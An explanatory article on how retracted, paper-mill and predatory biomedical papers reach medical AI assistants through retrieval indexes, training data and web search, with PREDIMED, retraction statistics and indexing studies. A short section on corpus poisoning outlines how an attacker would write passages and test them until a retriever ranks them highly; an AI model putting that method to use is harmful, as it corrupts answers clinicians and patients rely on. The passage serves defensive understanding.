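# Retracted, Paper-Mill and Predatory Publications in the Literature That Medical AI Systems Search

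## What are these publications, and how does a medical assistant come to read them?

Medical assistants are programs that answer questions from clinicians, researchers and patients. Each runs on a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text. Many search the biomedical literature before they answer and cite the articles they find. OpenEvidence, which is open only to health professionals, works this way. People also put medical questions to general chatbots such as ChatGPT and to research tools such as Consensus. The biomedical literature includes articles that journals have retracted, articles that businesses wrote for sale, and articles from journals that charged a fee but skipped peer review. Some of this material reaches the answers. *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature* (Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, 2026) scored nine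 tools and found none that handled retracted papers correctly throughout.

"Retracted" describes an article, "predatory" describes a journal, and "paper-mill" describes how a manuscript was produced. These labels give very different reasons for doubting a finding.

### What the labels mean

A retraction is a journal's formal statement that readers should no longer rely on a published paper. NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a recommended practice from an American standards body for publishers and libraries, takes its definition from the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors. Under that definition, the paper's faults may come from honest error, naïve mistakes or misconduct. The journal announces the retraction in a separate document, the retraction notice, and usually leaves the paper online deliberately.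 Taking down the full text is called removal, and NISO reserves it for rare situations such as a court order or a risk to someone's privacy.

Papers are retracted for many different reasons. In *A Personal Note on "Retraction Notes"*, Matsubara (2025) looked through 100 recent search results on retraction and obstetrics in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's free index. Sixty were retraction notes, of which twelve cited mishandled data, nine plagiarism, nine mishandled images, nine flawed methods and six duplicate publication. A plagiarised or duplicated article may well report a correct result.

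An expression of concern is a journal's warning that a paper may be unreliable, which editors issue before a retraction or instead of one. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE now advises editors to publish one when the doubts are substantial and credible but the information does not yet settle whether to correct or retract, or when an investigation will take several months. The *Canadian Medical Association Journal* faced a similar situation in July 2018. Researchers who had published a study of diet and metabolic syndrome there told the editors about irregularities in how the underlying trial had assigned people to diets, and could supply only a preliminary reanalysis. The editors alerted readers in a notice headed *Mediterranean diets and metabolic syndrome status in the PREDIMED randomized trial* (2018). COPE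 accepts an expression of concern as a permanent outcome, so a correction or retraction need not follow. The National Library of Medicine has had an index term for these notices since 2004, according to the Council of Science Editors' *Correcting the Literature*, so software can look them up.

Paper mills are businesses that produce manuscripts, often fabricated, and sell authorship of them. *BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) covers 18,710 advertisements from seven such businesses. On the website of one, apparently Ukrainian, a customer can open the "Medical Sciences" page and pick a topic and a place in the list of authors. Across all seven businesses, the median price of first authorship was 788 US dollars. COPE now names paper-mill use as a ground for retraction, but an editor has to identify the article first, and Richardson and colleagues warn that mills change an article's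 text between advertisement and publication to protect their clients. Most articles that investigators suspect of coming from a mill therefore carry no notice. When a publisher retracts hundreds of papers in one batch, the batch can also include authors who had no part in the fraud, and COPE recommends that editors offer them a fresh review before the notices appear.

A predatory journal takes authors' fees while misrepresenting or omitting peer review and other editorial work. *Predatory journals* (Grudniewicz et al., 2019) opens with the case of a woman referred to as Jane, who had exhausted the standard treatments for breast cancer. Her alternative-medicine practitioner gave her an article about vitamin infusions. Both thought it offered real hope until her son-in-law, one of the paper's co-authors, recognised the journal as predatory. Probably nobody had checked the article, though it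 could still have been correct. These journals trick many researchers into submitting, and a competent study can end up in one. *Predatory Journals* (2025), an editorial by the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), adds that early-career authors are especially vulnerable and that some predatory journals have got into the indexes despite vetting.

The line between predatory and legitimate journals is unclear. Grudniewicz and colleagues discussed a consensus definition of predatory journals for 12 hours, then left the quality of peer review out of it because too many legitimate journals keep their reviews private for anyone to judge. Some journals appear as legitimate on one existing list and as predatory on another.

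Hijacked journals are easy to confuse with predatory ones. To hijack a journal, a fraudster copies its identity, including its title and ISSN (the serial number that identifies a periodical), sets up a website under that identity, and sells publication on it. For example, an author might pay the cloned site of a university department's physiotherapy journal to publish a trial of knee exercises. The trial would then carry the citation details of a journal whose editors never saw it. Blocking every article under that title would also exclude the genuine ones, which are as good as they were before the hijacking. Hijacking and paper milling can overlap. Richardson and colleagues found one Indian business advertising places in small regional journals, many of them probably hijacked.

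### PREDIMED: retracted, then republished

PREDIMED, a large Spanish diet trial, shows how little readers can sometimes conclude from the word "retracted" alone. The investigators assigned 7,447 people aged 55 to 80 to a Mediterranean diet with free olive oil, the same diet with free nuts, or advice to eat less fat. All the participants were at high cardiovascular risk but had no cardiovascular disease. In 2013 the investigators reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the two Mediterranean diets cut the combined rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by about 30 per cent.

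In 2017 John Carlisle screened the baseline data of more than 5,000 trials for differences between groups that random assignment would rarely produce, and PREDIMED was among the trials he flagged (Bastian 2018, *A Mediterranean diet trial's retraction and republication leaves a trail of questions*). The investigators then disclosed that 1,588 participants, 21 per cent of the total, had not been properly randomised or might not have been. Staff had given 425 of them the same diet as a household member who had joined earlier. One centre had assigned diets to whole clinics instead of individuals, and another had used its randomisation table inconsistently. In *Retraction and Republication*, Serra-Majem, Ruiz-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2018) withdrew the paper over these "irregularities in the randomization procedures". *PREDIMED Study Retraction and Republication*, from Harvard's Nutrition Source,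 dates both the retraction and the corrected report to 13 June 2018.

These lapses matter because researchers rely on randomisation to attribute a difference in outcomes to the diet. Relatives and neighbours share habits, doctors and incomes, so when they are assigned to the same group, those shared factors could also explain the difference, and the sample is less informative than its size suggests. In their new report, *Primary prevention of cardiovascular disease with a Mediterranean diet supplemented ...*, Estruch and colleagues (2018) adjusted for the participants' characteristics at the start and for each person's estimated probability of being assigned to a given group. The hazard ratio, which compares the rate of events in a diet group with the rate in the control group, was 0.69 for olive oil (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.91) and 0.72 for nuts (0.54 to 0.95). The 2013 figures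 were 0.70 and 0.72. Dropping all 1,588 doubtful participants gave similar results.

The wording changed between 2013 and 2018, from a claim that the diet "reduced the incidence" of cardiovascular events to a weaker claim about cause, that the incidence "was lower among those assigned" to it.

According to Harvard's Nutrition Source, the conclusion is largely unchanged, but Bastian disagrees. She objects that the reanalysis had no protocol, so nobody can tell whether the investigators reported it selectively. She also notes that of the three outcomes the trial combined, only stroke showed a significant difference, and not in every analysis. The control group at first received only a leaflet while the other groups got regular training sessions, and two Cochrane reviews (systematic reviews of the evidence on a treatment) had already excluded the trial over its control group. Only her first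 objection is about the reanalysis itself. The weak control group was already a problem in 2013, and the retraction did not fix it.

ICMJE's *Corrections and Version Control* allows "retraction with republication" in cases like this, where an honest error leads to a major change in results or interpretation, the underlying science still appears valid, and the new version survives further review. Such cases are exceptional, and readers should not expect a typical retracted paper to have a sound successor. Still, this one shows that a claim can remain defensible after the article that reported it is retracted. An assistant that cites the 2013 paper for the 30 per cent figure gives a defensible number but relies on a paper its own authors have withdrawn. It should instead cite the 2018 report and mention the randomisation problems. A filter that suppressed every claim made in a retracted paper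 would also remove this finding, which is disputed but still defensible.

### From a clinical question to a cited answer

The same trial can illustrate how an assistant works. Suppose a general practitioner asks, "Does a Mediterranean diet prevent heart attacks and strokes in a 62-year-old with diabetes and no heart disease?" Many assistants answer such questions using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first searches a collection of texts and a language model then writes an answer from the passages found.

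The corpus is the collection of documents that the assistant searches. For a medical product, it might hold PubMed abstracts, open-access articles and clinical guidelines. Before anyone asks a question, software splits each document into passages, because whole articles are too long to compare and to pass to the model in bulk. An abstract may form one passage and a full article several dozen. If a paper's retraction is marked only in its title or in a separate notice, a passage from its results section can reach the model with no sign of the retraction.

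Next, a component called the retriever ranks the passages by how well they match the question. One family of methods counts shared words and gives rare words more weight, so "Mediterranean" counts for more than "prevent". Another turns the question and every passage into vectors, long lists of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. With **q** as the question's vector and **p** as the passage's, a common score is the cosine of the angle between them:

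similarity(**q**, **p**) = (**q** · **p**) / (‖**q**‖ ‖**p**‖)

A score near 1 means that the two texts concern much the same thing. The score does not measure whether the passage is true or whether the journal has retracted it. PREDIMED's 2013 and 2018 abstracts describe the same participants, diets and outcomes under nearly the same title, so both should score high on the practitioner's question. Some systems also favor recent or much-cited work. Citation counts would not have helped here, because the 2013 paper had 1,759 citations when the journal retracted it, according to Retraction Watch's *Does the Mediterranean diet prevent heart attacks?* (2018).

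The system keeps only the top few passages, perhaps five or ten, and pastes them into the model's input with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. The model then writes a paragraph with references. An accurate reference shows only which document a sentence came from, though to the practitioner it looks like assurance that the claim is sound.

### Three routes into the answer

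The stored index is one of three ways an unreliable paper can get into an answer. If a journal retracts a paper after the index was last updated, the index won't show the retraction until someone refreshes it. But operators can delete a document from the index so that the retriever can no longer return it.

The second route is the model's training data, which requires no search. A model trained on thousands of articles, news stories and recipe sites that report PREDIMED's result can repeat it, often without citing a source. The training data ends at some date and contains no record of later retractions. Deleting the original paper from a database doesn't change a model already trained on it.

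The third route is live web search, in which the assistant sends a query to a search engine when the question comes in and reads the pages that come back. This can be the most current route, because a publisher's page may display the retraction notice. It can also lead to an outdated copy on another site. For example, a teaching site at Sapienza University of Rome holds a copy of Estruch, Martínez-González and colleagues (2013). The publication history printed on it ends with an update in February 2014, more than four years before the paper was retracted.

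Products combine these routes. A model may write its search query from imperfect recall of its training data, read two web pages and an indexed abstract, and fill the gaps from training. The finished answer may not show which source each part came from, and filtering these publications out of one route does not stop them from arriving through the others.

### How far this resembles poisoning

Security researchers use the term corpus poisoning for an attack that plants documents in a collection so that a system will retrieve them and give the answer the attacker wants. Such a document has to rank among the top few passages for the chosen question, and its text has to push the model towards the chosen answer. A fabricated trial report from a paper mill can meet both conditions without anyone intending it. It matches questions on its topic because it uses the same vocabulary, and its abstract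 usually ends in a clear positive result, the kind of statement a model draws on when it composes an answer. It may also have a journal name, a permanent identifier and an entry in an index, which a planted web page lacks.

The difference is that nobody aimed these papers at the system. PREDIMED's investigators were not trying to deceive anyone. Predatory publishers deceive authors to collect fees. Paper mills and their customers deceive editors and the committees that decide on degrees and promotions. The 18,710 advertisements that Richardson and colleagues collected reflect this focus on careers. About 12,000 of them mention Scopus, a commercial citation database whose journal rankings count in many academic careers, and 21 mention PubMed or MEDLINE, though most of the products advertised were not medical.

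Accidental contamination is concentrated where journals are easy to publish in and careers depend on publications. A paper mill's customer has no reason to care whether an AI system retrieves the paper. An attacker would start by choosing a question whose answer is worth corrupting, then write several passages to match it and test them against a retriever until they ranked highly.

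## How much of the biomedical literature is retracted, fabricated or predatory?

Researchers can count retractions because journals publish a notice for each one. They can only estimate the share of fabricated papers that journals have not caught, using wording, images or facts about the authors, and their estimates for medicine range from about 3 per cent to over 20 per cent. Estimates of how much of the literature appears in predatory journals depend on whose list of those journals researchers use.

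### Retractions

The fullest public record of retractions is the Retraction Watch database. A non-profit group of that name built it, and Crossref, a registry of identifiers for scholarly papers, took it over in 2023. The database held more than 38,000 retractions in January 2023, according to Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2023), and over 66,000 by 22 August 2026, according to the newsletter Popular Epistemology. Totals taken from it are not always comparable, because it also lists expressions of concern, corrections and reinstatements. Scancar, Byrne and colleagues (2026) started from 64,457 records in June 2025 and had to remove such entries for *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*.

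The database covers every field. For the health and basic life sciences alone, The Scientist's *Rising retraction rates* shows a steady increase in retractions since 2005, with a spike of almost 8,000 in 2023. The total across all fields that year was a record of more than 10,000. The figure for 2025 was more than 5,000, according to a US National Academies report summarised in UA.News' *National Academies call for faster research corrections and retractions*.

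Hindawi, an open-access publisher that Wiley bought in January 2021, accounts for much of the spike. Wiley later retracted nearly 11,000 suspected paper-mill papers and closed 19 journals over two years, according to Scancar and colleagues. *Pub-Guard-LLM* (Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2025) reports about 8,000 Hindawi retractions in 2023. The fall in retractions since then is therefore weak evidence that journals now publish fewer fakes.

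*How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (Oppenlaender, 2026) compares ten publishers using a copy of the database downloaded in February 2026. Hindawi published less than 1 per cent of the ten publishers' papers but had 11,486 of their 46,087 retractions, a quarter of the total. IEEE, an engineering society, had another 10,094, nearly all of them conference papers, which a medical AI system would rarely search. Six of the other eight publishers compare as follows.

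| Publisher | Retractions, 1997 to early 2026 | Per 10,000 papers | Median days from publication to retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 11,486 | 320.02 | 480 |
| Springer Nature | 7,534 | 9.06 | 643 |
| Elsevier | 6,520 | 3.97 | 558 |
| Wiley | 3,817 | 6.21 | 940 |
| Taylor & Francis | 2,314 | 6.50 | 758 |
| PLoS | 1,080 | 26.82 | 1,568 |

A low retraction rate can mean that a publisher has few bad papers or that it has not looked very hard for them, so the rates are not a ranking of honesty. Hindawi's rate is about 80 times Elsevier's, but it reflects a large investigation into journals that paper mills had already got into. Elsevier has retracted 6,520 papers in all fields since 1997. In cancer research alone, software built by Scancar and colleagues flagged 39,753 Elsevier papers as resembling paper-mill work. Even if two-thirds of those flags were wrong, the remainder would be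 about twice the number Elsevier has retracted.

Few published papers are retracted. Oppenlaender's totals give a share of about 0.11 per cent, or about 0.08 per cent without Hindawi. The National Academies put the share below 0.22 per cent for any single year, according to UA.News. *Retraction data are still useless* (2026), a blog post from the University of Regensburg, gives 0.02 to 0.04 per cent for articles overall and around 0.2 per cent for current rates. Much of the difference arises because the overall figures include decades in which journals retracted very little. Figures for the most recent years are incomplete because papers are retracted almost 2.4 years after publication on average.

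The Regensburg post argues that these percentages are irrelevant because, by its estimate, 40 to over 80 per cent of the unretracted literature is unreliable. "Unreliable" covers far more than "fabricated", so that range is not an estimate of fraud. But I think the post's criticism of retraction data is fair, because retractions show which problems journals have dealt with and are a poor sample of the problems that exist.

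### Fabricated papers that no journal has retracted

Retraction notices give a minimum count of paper-mill papers. Scancar and colleagues found 5,657 retracted papers in PubMed that carried Retraction Watch's "Paper Mill" tag. That count involves some judgement, because Retraction Watch's staff assign the tag based on their reading of each publisher's notice, and publishers vary widely in how they investigate and explain retractions. Estimates of the number of undetected papers are inferred from either facts about the authors or the wording of the papers.

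Sabel and colleagues' red-flag method uses facts about the authors, such as whether they work at a hospital. Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of this kind, that over a fifth of newly published medical articles have problems that may lead to retraction. The method's main weakness is that many honest authors have the same traits.

Based on figures in *The landscape of problematic papers in the field of non-coding RNA* (Lou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a rule that flagged every paper in that field with a hospital or other healthcare affiliation would have caught 93.5 per cent of the retracted papers, but it would also have flagged 59 per cent of the whole field. Journals have retracted only 3 in every 100 of the flagged papers. Some of the other 97 may be undetected fakes, but the rule cannot distinguish them from genuine papers. It would also catch far fewer of the retracted papers from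 outside China, only 20.4 per cent of which had a healthcare affiliation. A method that combines several flags should do better, but the "over a fifth" figure is still a share of papers with suspicious traits, some of which are genuine.

The best-known estimates based on papers' wording appeared in *Nature* in 2023, in "How big is science's fake-paper problem?" Chen and colleagues summarise the finding as 1.5 to 2 per cent of all scientific papers published in 2022 closely resembling paper-mill products. Scancar and colleagues give the corresponding figure for biology and medicine as 3 per cent, and the number of suspected paper-mill papers over the past 20 years as more than 400,000. Such estimates can be too high, because honest authors also use stock phrases, or too low, because papers from mills whose style nobody has yet identified go undetected.

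### The cancer classifier

Scancar and colleagues' study in the *BMJ* is the most detailed attempt to estimate the share of paper-mill papers from their wording. They trained BERT, a language model, to distinguish 2,202 cancer papers that journals had retracted as paper-mill work from 2,202 presumed genuine ones. The model scores each sentence of the title and abstract and averages the scores. On held-out papers from the same sources, it flagged 87 per cent of the paper-mill papers (its sensitivity) and correctly classified 96 per cent of the genuine ones (its specificity). On a separate set, for which specialists in image manipulation had supplied the suspect papers, sensitivity was 87 per cent and specificity was 99 per cent.

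The researchers then ran the model on 2,647,471 cancer papers published from 1999 to 2024. It flagged 261,245 of them, or 9.87 per cent. The narrow 95 per cent confidence interval, 9.83 to 9.90, accounts only for sampling variation, not for papers that the model misclassified.

A standard formula does make that allowance:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

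The true share would be about 7 per cent if the specificity is 96 per cent, and about 10 per cent if it is 99 per cent. Scancar and colleagues calculate that if 10 per cent of cancer papers really came from mills, about 30 per cent of the flags would be false.

The study's main weakness is that both calculations assume the model is as accurate on ordinary papers as it was on the test papers. The genuine papers in the tests came largely from four prestigious journals and from Sweden, Finland and Norway. A genuine but formulaic paper from an overworked hospital department might look much more like a paper mill's product. If the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of such papers, that could account for the whole 9.87 per cent, even if none of the flagged papers were fake.

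Some evidence supports a less bleak reading. The model flagged only around 1 per cent of papers from the early 2000s, so it cannot have wrongly flagged many honest papers from those years. It also flagged 72 per cent of 873 papers in which other researchers had found wrongly identified cell lines or genetic reagents, without having access to those findings.

It is harder to tell whether the model has partly learned to recognise Chinese scientific English. It flagged 36 per cent of cancer papers from Chinese institutions and 2 per cent of American ones. Scancar and colleagues are partly reassured that 90 per cent of the papers it missed were Chinese, compared with 47 per cent of all the test papers. But this is weaker evidence than it looks, because only paper-mill papers count as misses. Chinese institutions produced most of the known paper-mill papers but few of the genuine ones, so most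 misses would be Chinese in any case. A better test would use a large, varied set of verified Chinese papers, which the researchers recommend assembling.

The study also excludes clinical trials and literature reviews, because paper mills probably use different templates for them. Its figure of 9.87 per cent is therefore an inference about original cancer articles, and most of the suspect ones are in laboratory biology, treatment development and diagnosis. The study does not estimate how many clinical trials are fabricated, although trials are the studies a doctor would most want an assistant to find.

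### Growth, editors and brokers

The flagged share of each year's cancer papers rose to more than 15 per cent by the early 2020s. In the top tenth of journals by impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal, it passed 10 per cent in 2022, so restricting a search to prestigious journals would not remove the problem. The numbers levelled off after 2022. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may be acting against paper mills, that mills may have changed their templates once generative AI arrived, or that PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent papers. Under either of the last two explanations, the levelling off would not mean that the problem had eased.

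Richardson and colleagues reported a similar trend in *PNAS* in 2025. According to Lou and colleagues' summary, fraudulent publication, including the output of organised mills, is growing faster than legitimate research. However, growth estimates count only detected fraud. If more people check images and report their suspicions, the detected total will rise even when the underlying amount does not.

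Lou and colleagues also use the *PNAS* study to explain how the papers get published. Mills act as brokers, steering manuscripts towards journals that will take them, and their operatives can become guest editors or join editorial boards. Some have impersonated well-known scholars to do so. A compromised editor can let through dozens of papers, which would help to explain why bad papers bunch together. In the non-coding RNA literature, 20 journals published 14.4 per cent of the papers but had 57.1 per cent of the retractions.

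### Predatory articles in PubMed and PubMed Central

There is no agreed figure for the share of articles in PubMed, or in PubMed Central, the National Library of Medicine's free full-text archive, that come from predatory journals. Researchers calculate the share by matching a list of predatory journals against the index and counting the articles, so the result depends on the judgements made in compiling the list. Existing lists disagree about some journals, and two researchers can therefore count the same index correctly and report quite different shares.

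Whether hundreds of thousands of papers, many of them probably sound, count as predatory depends on how one classifies Hindawi. It published 358,879 papers between 1997 and 2026, by Oppenlaender's count, and about 97 per cent of them have not been retracted. Someone compiling a list of predatory publishers might include all of Hindawi because mills had got into so many of its journals, or leave it out because they reserve the label for publishers that deceive their authors.

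Scancar and colleagues' model flagged about 67 per cent of the cancer papers in the *European Review for Medical and Pharmacological Sciences* as possible paper-mill products. If those flags are right, the journal has a serious problem with what it accepts. But that would not show whether it misled authors about peer review, because mills also deceive journals that do review.

Maxim Topaz and colleagues looked for a different fault, invented references, in PubMed Central's open-access collection. They checked the references of 2,471,758 papers and found 2,810 papers citing at least one publication that does not exist, according to HealthDay's *Audit Study Reveals Fabricated References Used in Number of Medical Papers* (2026). The rate rose from one paper in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The check left out the 23 per cent of references without a PubMed identifier,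 so it may have missed some invented ones. An invented reference is a sign of carelessness, probably often with a chatbot, but the paper's own data may be real, so these papers don't belong in an estimate of paper-mill output.

### Non-coding RNA, a badly affected field

Non-coding RNAs are molecules that cells copy from DNA but do not translate into proteins. Thousands exist, and researchers have linked many of them to cancer. This makes it easy to fabricate a plausible paper by choosing an RNA and a tumour and reporting that one affects the other. Few reviewers will know enough about an obscure RNA to object.

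Lou and colleagues gathered 153,943 papers on the subject from 2000 to 2023. Journals had retracted 2,961 of them (1.92 per cent), compared with an average of 0.08 per cent across all disciplines. The researchers tied 1,165 of the 2,961 retractions to paper mills. Readers had commented on 9,108 of the papers (5.92 per cent) on PubPeer, a website for criticism of published research, compared with 0.27 per cent across all disciplines.

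PubPeer comments are allegations, and some are trivial. Lou and colleagues read the comments on 100 papers that journals had not retracted, and for 95 of them the comments concerned image or data manipulation, ethical approval or patients' consent. It is reasonable to infer from this that most of the commented papers are unreliable, but the comments don't prove it.

Bad papers are also concentrated in certain topics. Lou and colleagues used a published map of PubMed that places abstracts with similar wording close together. In the map's cancer region, journals had retracted 6.1 per cent of the 30,339 papers on non-coding RNA, and readers had questioned 18.3 per cent. In one small cluster of 452 papers, 416 had "osteosarcoma" (a bone cancer) in the title, and most followed a few stock title formats. The researchers ran image-checking software on 325 papers from this cluster that nobody had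 retracted or questioned, and it flagged 124 (38.1 per cent) for suspected image duplication within the paper. A person still needs to check these flags, but they suggest that many papers in the cluster have not yet been read critically.

Lou and colleagues report even higher rates for little-studied molecules. Among papers on microRNAs (a short type of non-coding RNA) with at most 10 publications each, they report that 20.2 per cent (47 of 233) were retracted. But for PubPeer comments, they count 587 papers on microRNAs with fewer than 10 publications, a narrower group that should not be larger. The retraction figure may leave out molecules with no retractions, and the comment figure those with no comments. If so, 20.2 per cent overstates the rate for obscure microRNAs in general. Their explanation for why mills would favour such molecules is still plausible, but the size of the effect is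 uncertain.

### From the whole literature to a single question

Because an assistant retrieves only a handful of passages on one topic, what matters is the share of bad papers on that topic. If the share is *f* and the system retrieves *k* papers independently of one another, the chance that at least one is bad is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

The table applies this to ten retrieved papers, using rates from Lou and colleagues and Scancar and colleagues.

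| Body of papers | Share | Kind of figure | Chance of at least one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All disciplines, retracted | 0.08% | Count | 0.8% |
| Non-coding RNA, retracted | 1.92% | Count | 18% |
| Non-coding RNA, cancer region, retracted | 6.1% | Count | 47% |
| Non-coding RNA, cancer region, questioned on PubPeer | 18.3% | Count of allegations | 87% |
| Cancer research, resembling paper-mill work | 9.87% | Inference | 65% |
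| Gastric cancer, resembling paper-mill work | 22% | Inference | 92% |
| Cancer survivorship and supportive care, resembling paper-mill work | under 2% | Inference | under 18% |

Among people asking about cancer, a researcher who wants to know which microRNAs slow the growth of gastric tumours is much more likely to get an answer that rests partly on a fabricated paper than a patient who wants to know how to manage fatigue after chemotherapy. A figure of 3 per cent for all biomedicine would mislead both of them.

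The formula is only a rough guide because retrieved papers are not independent. Papers written from one template have very similar wording, so a question that matches one may well retrieve several, while other questions on the same subject may retrieve none. The average doesn't show this clustering either, and it can be meaningless for an obscure topic. If only six papers exist on a particular RNA in a particular tumour, and one mill wrote four of them, most of what the assistant can find on that topic is fabricated, however clean the rest of the literature is.

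## Why do these papers stay in databases and in the text collections built for AI?

Journals almost never delete a paper they have retracted. The paper keeps its web page, its identifier and its entries in PubMed and other indexes, and the publisher and databases add labels and links around the text to mark the retraction. Someone who opens the journal's page will usually see these, but software that copies the text into a corpus may omit them all. Articles from predatory journals can enter the same collections because American funding rules require some authors to deposit their papers in a public archive, whichever journal published them.

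### Why journals keep what they retract

By the time a journal retracts a paper, some people have cited it, some have pooled its results in a systematic review, and a few may have changed how they treat patients. They need to find the paper again, see that the journal has withdrawn it and learn why. If the journal deleted it, their references would no longer lead to the paper, and copies saved elsewhere would still circulate with no retraction notice to correct them.

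NISO therefore lists deleting a database record instead of updating it as one of the practices that cause problems. Even when a court order or a privacy risk forces a journal to remove the full text, NISO wants a "tombstone" page with the title and the authors' names to stay up. This policy works for a person who looks at the whole page, but a retriever ranks passages by their wording, and the retracted text matches a question as well as it did before the retraction.

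### How PubMed, Crossref and publishers record a retraction

PubMed has one record for a retracted article and another for its retraction notice. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Errata, Retractions, and Other Linked Citations in PubMed*, the notice gets the publication type "Retraction Notice" and the article gets "Retracted Publication". The records also link to each other, with the phrase "Retraction of" on the notice and "Retraction in" on the article.

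For software, the publication type is the most useful of these labels. A company that builds an index from PubMed can use one search condition to leave out every article labeled as retracted, but it must repeat the search as new retractions appear. If it copies only titles and abstracts, it can't filter by publication type later. Each developer makes this choice separately, so a clinician can't tell from "searches PubMed" whether an assistant's index includes retracted articles.

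The library's rules leave gaps in the labels. Its staff label an article as retracted only if the journal publishes a citable notice clearly stating that an author, an author's lawyer, the head of the department or laboratory, or the editor is withdrawing the whole article. When a journal withdraws only one table or graph, the library treats the notice as an erratum, so a filter for retracted publications would let the article through with the bad table or graph still in it. The labels also don't distinguish honest error from fraud.

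When a retracted paper is republished in corrected form, the original record carries the phrase "Retracted and republished in" and the new record carries "Retracted and republished from". The library gives PREDIMED as an example. Software that follows the link between its records could get from the 2013 report to the corrected 2018 one.

Publishers register each article with Crossref to obtain a DOI, a permanent identifier, and supply metadata such as its title, authors and date. When a publisher retracts an article, it can register the notice under a separate DOI with a machine-readable link to the original, and databases that take records from Crossref can pick up the change. If the publisher never registers the link, Crossref cannot pass it on. Crossref also distributes the Retraction Watch database, which has been free for anyone to reuse since September 2023 (Salami, McCumber and Schneider,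 2024, *Reassessment of the Agreement in Retraction Indexing Across 4 Multidisciplinary Sources*).

### The same paper with and without a label

In an interview for Retraction Watch's *‘A threat to the integrity of scientific publishing’* (2024), the librarian Caitlin Bakker, who chaired NISO's working group, described how her team searched for 441 retracted public-health papers in 11 resources, including PubMed, Scopus and the citation index Web of Science. They found over 2,800 records of these papers, fewer than half of which identified the paper as retracted. Fewer than 5 per cent of the papers had a retraction label in every resource that listed them. Even within one database, the label could be in the title for one paper, the abstract for another and a different field for a third.

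An earlier study that Bakker co-wrote had a similar result. Only 10 of 144 retracted mental-health papers (7 per cent) were labelled as retracted on every platform, according to The Publication Plan's *Inconsistency in retraction notices across bibliographic platforms* (2018). The two samples come from different fields, so they don't establish a decline. But Bakker told Retraction Watch that in about eight years of work on the problem she had seen no meaningful improvement for people searching.

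Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing across 4 multidisciplinary sources*, merged the retraction lists of Crossref, Retraction Watch, Scopus and Web of Science. Of the listed items each source covered, Scopus had no retraction label on 32 per cent, Crossref on 7 per cent and Web of Science on 4 per cent. According to Salami and colleagues' summary of the study, the sources disagreed on over one in five of 49,924 DOIs. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* extends the comparison to 11 databases and 85,392 items. It still finds low agreement, even though it judges each database only on the items that database covers.

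Some of this disagreement arises because databases mix up retracted articles and retraction notices. When Schneider and colleagues examined 201 of the listed items by hand, they found 115 retracted articles and 59 retraction notices. A database is right not to mark a notice as retracted, so the raw percentages probably overstate how many retracted articles go unmarked.

Tesseract Academy's *Scholarly Record Ontology*, a self-published analysis, reports the same mix-up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works. OpenAlex marks 94.5 per cent of retraction notices as retracted research, while Crossref does so for 0.91 per cent. The analysis also found that of 137,243 DOIs marked as retracted in at least one of four registers, only 26,407 (19 per cent) were marked in all four. Mislabelled notices and any differences in what the registers cover will have lowered that figure. In the same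 analysis, the two datasets that Crossref publishes, its own and Retraction Watch's, agree on 72 per cent of the retracted DOIs between them. A developer who checks papers against only one could miss retractions recorded in the other.

Mislabelled notices can also harm an assistant directly. If its developers delete everything that OpenAlex marks as retracted, they will remove most of the retracted articles but also nearly all the retraction notices. If another copy of a retracted article then enters the index from a different source, the index will no longer contain the notice of its retraction.

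### What NISO recommends

NISO approved its recommendations in June 2024 to reduce these inconsistencies. They are voluntary. They ask a publisher that retracts an article to do the following, among other things:

- Put "RETRACTED:" in front of the title, in English whatever the language of the article. The colon helps to tell a retracted paper from one about, for example, "Retracted Teeth".
- Watermark the PDF, add the date of retraction to the first page, and run a header reading "RETRACTED ON" and the date.
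- Publish the notice as a separate document that anyone can read for free, with links in both directions between it and the article.
- Send machine-readable word of the retraction to the databases and archives that received the article, and consider telling repositories that may hold the accepted manuscript.

Databases should display the prefix, include it in downloaded citations, and supply the retraction status through the interfaces that other software uses to collect records.

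If publishers and databases did all this, many of the inconsistencies Bakker found would disappear, because the label would be part of the title and would appear wherever the title appears. The studies by Bakker and by Schneider and colleagues used data from 2023, so they cannot show whether practice has improved since.

Some gaps would remain even with full compliance with NISO's recommendations. NISO recommends that publishers give the reason for a retraction but does not class it as essential, because the law may restrict what they can disclose. It warns that people and machines may take a missing tag to mean no such concern exists. Software therefore can't rely on metadata to distinguish a plagiarised but accurate trial from a fabricated one.

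Expressions of concern are even easier to miss. Publishers generally leave the title unchanged and add no watermark, so an article under investigation reads the same as it did before. The warning is in a separate notice and a link. NISO also acknowledges that a publisher may not know where all the copies of an article are.

### From the journal to a stored passage

Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper in *The Lancet* purported to show a link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The journal retracted it in 2010, and few retractions are better known. Even so, when a developer's software gathers text about vaccination for an AI assistant, information about the retraction can get lost at several points in the process.

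The retraction notice is a separate document, so it is indexed as a separate passage. A typical notice is short and concerns how the study was done, so it may rank below passages that discuss vaccines and autism at length and miss the top ten. The metadata links the article to the notice, but a retriever that ranks text doesn't follow that link. Some notices are also hard to find or recognise. Retraction Watch noted when interviewing Bakker that fewer than half of the notices in her study met COPE's requirements. Publishers had put some behind a paywall and had failed to identify some as retractions.

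A database can mark a retraction in the paper's title, which keeps the warning closer to the text. Web of Science lists Wakefield's paper under a title that begins "RETRACTED: Ileal-lymphoid-nodular hyperplasia". But Elizabeth Suelzer, who studied citations to the paper, told Retraction Watch (2021) that only some of them included the prefix. Software that takes titles from reference lists, or from a database record older than the retraction, may get the title without the prefix.

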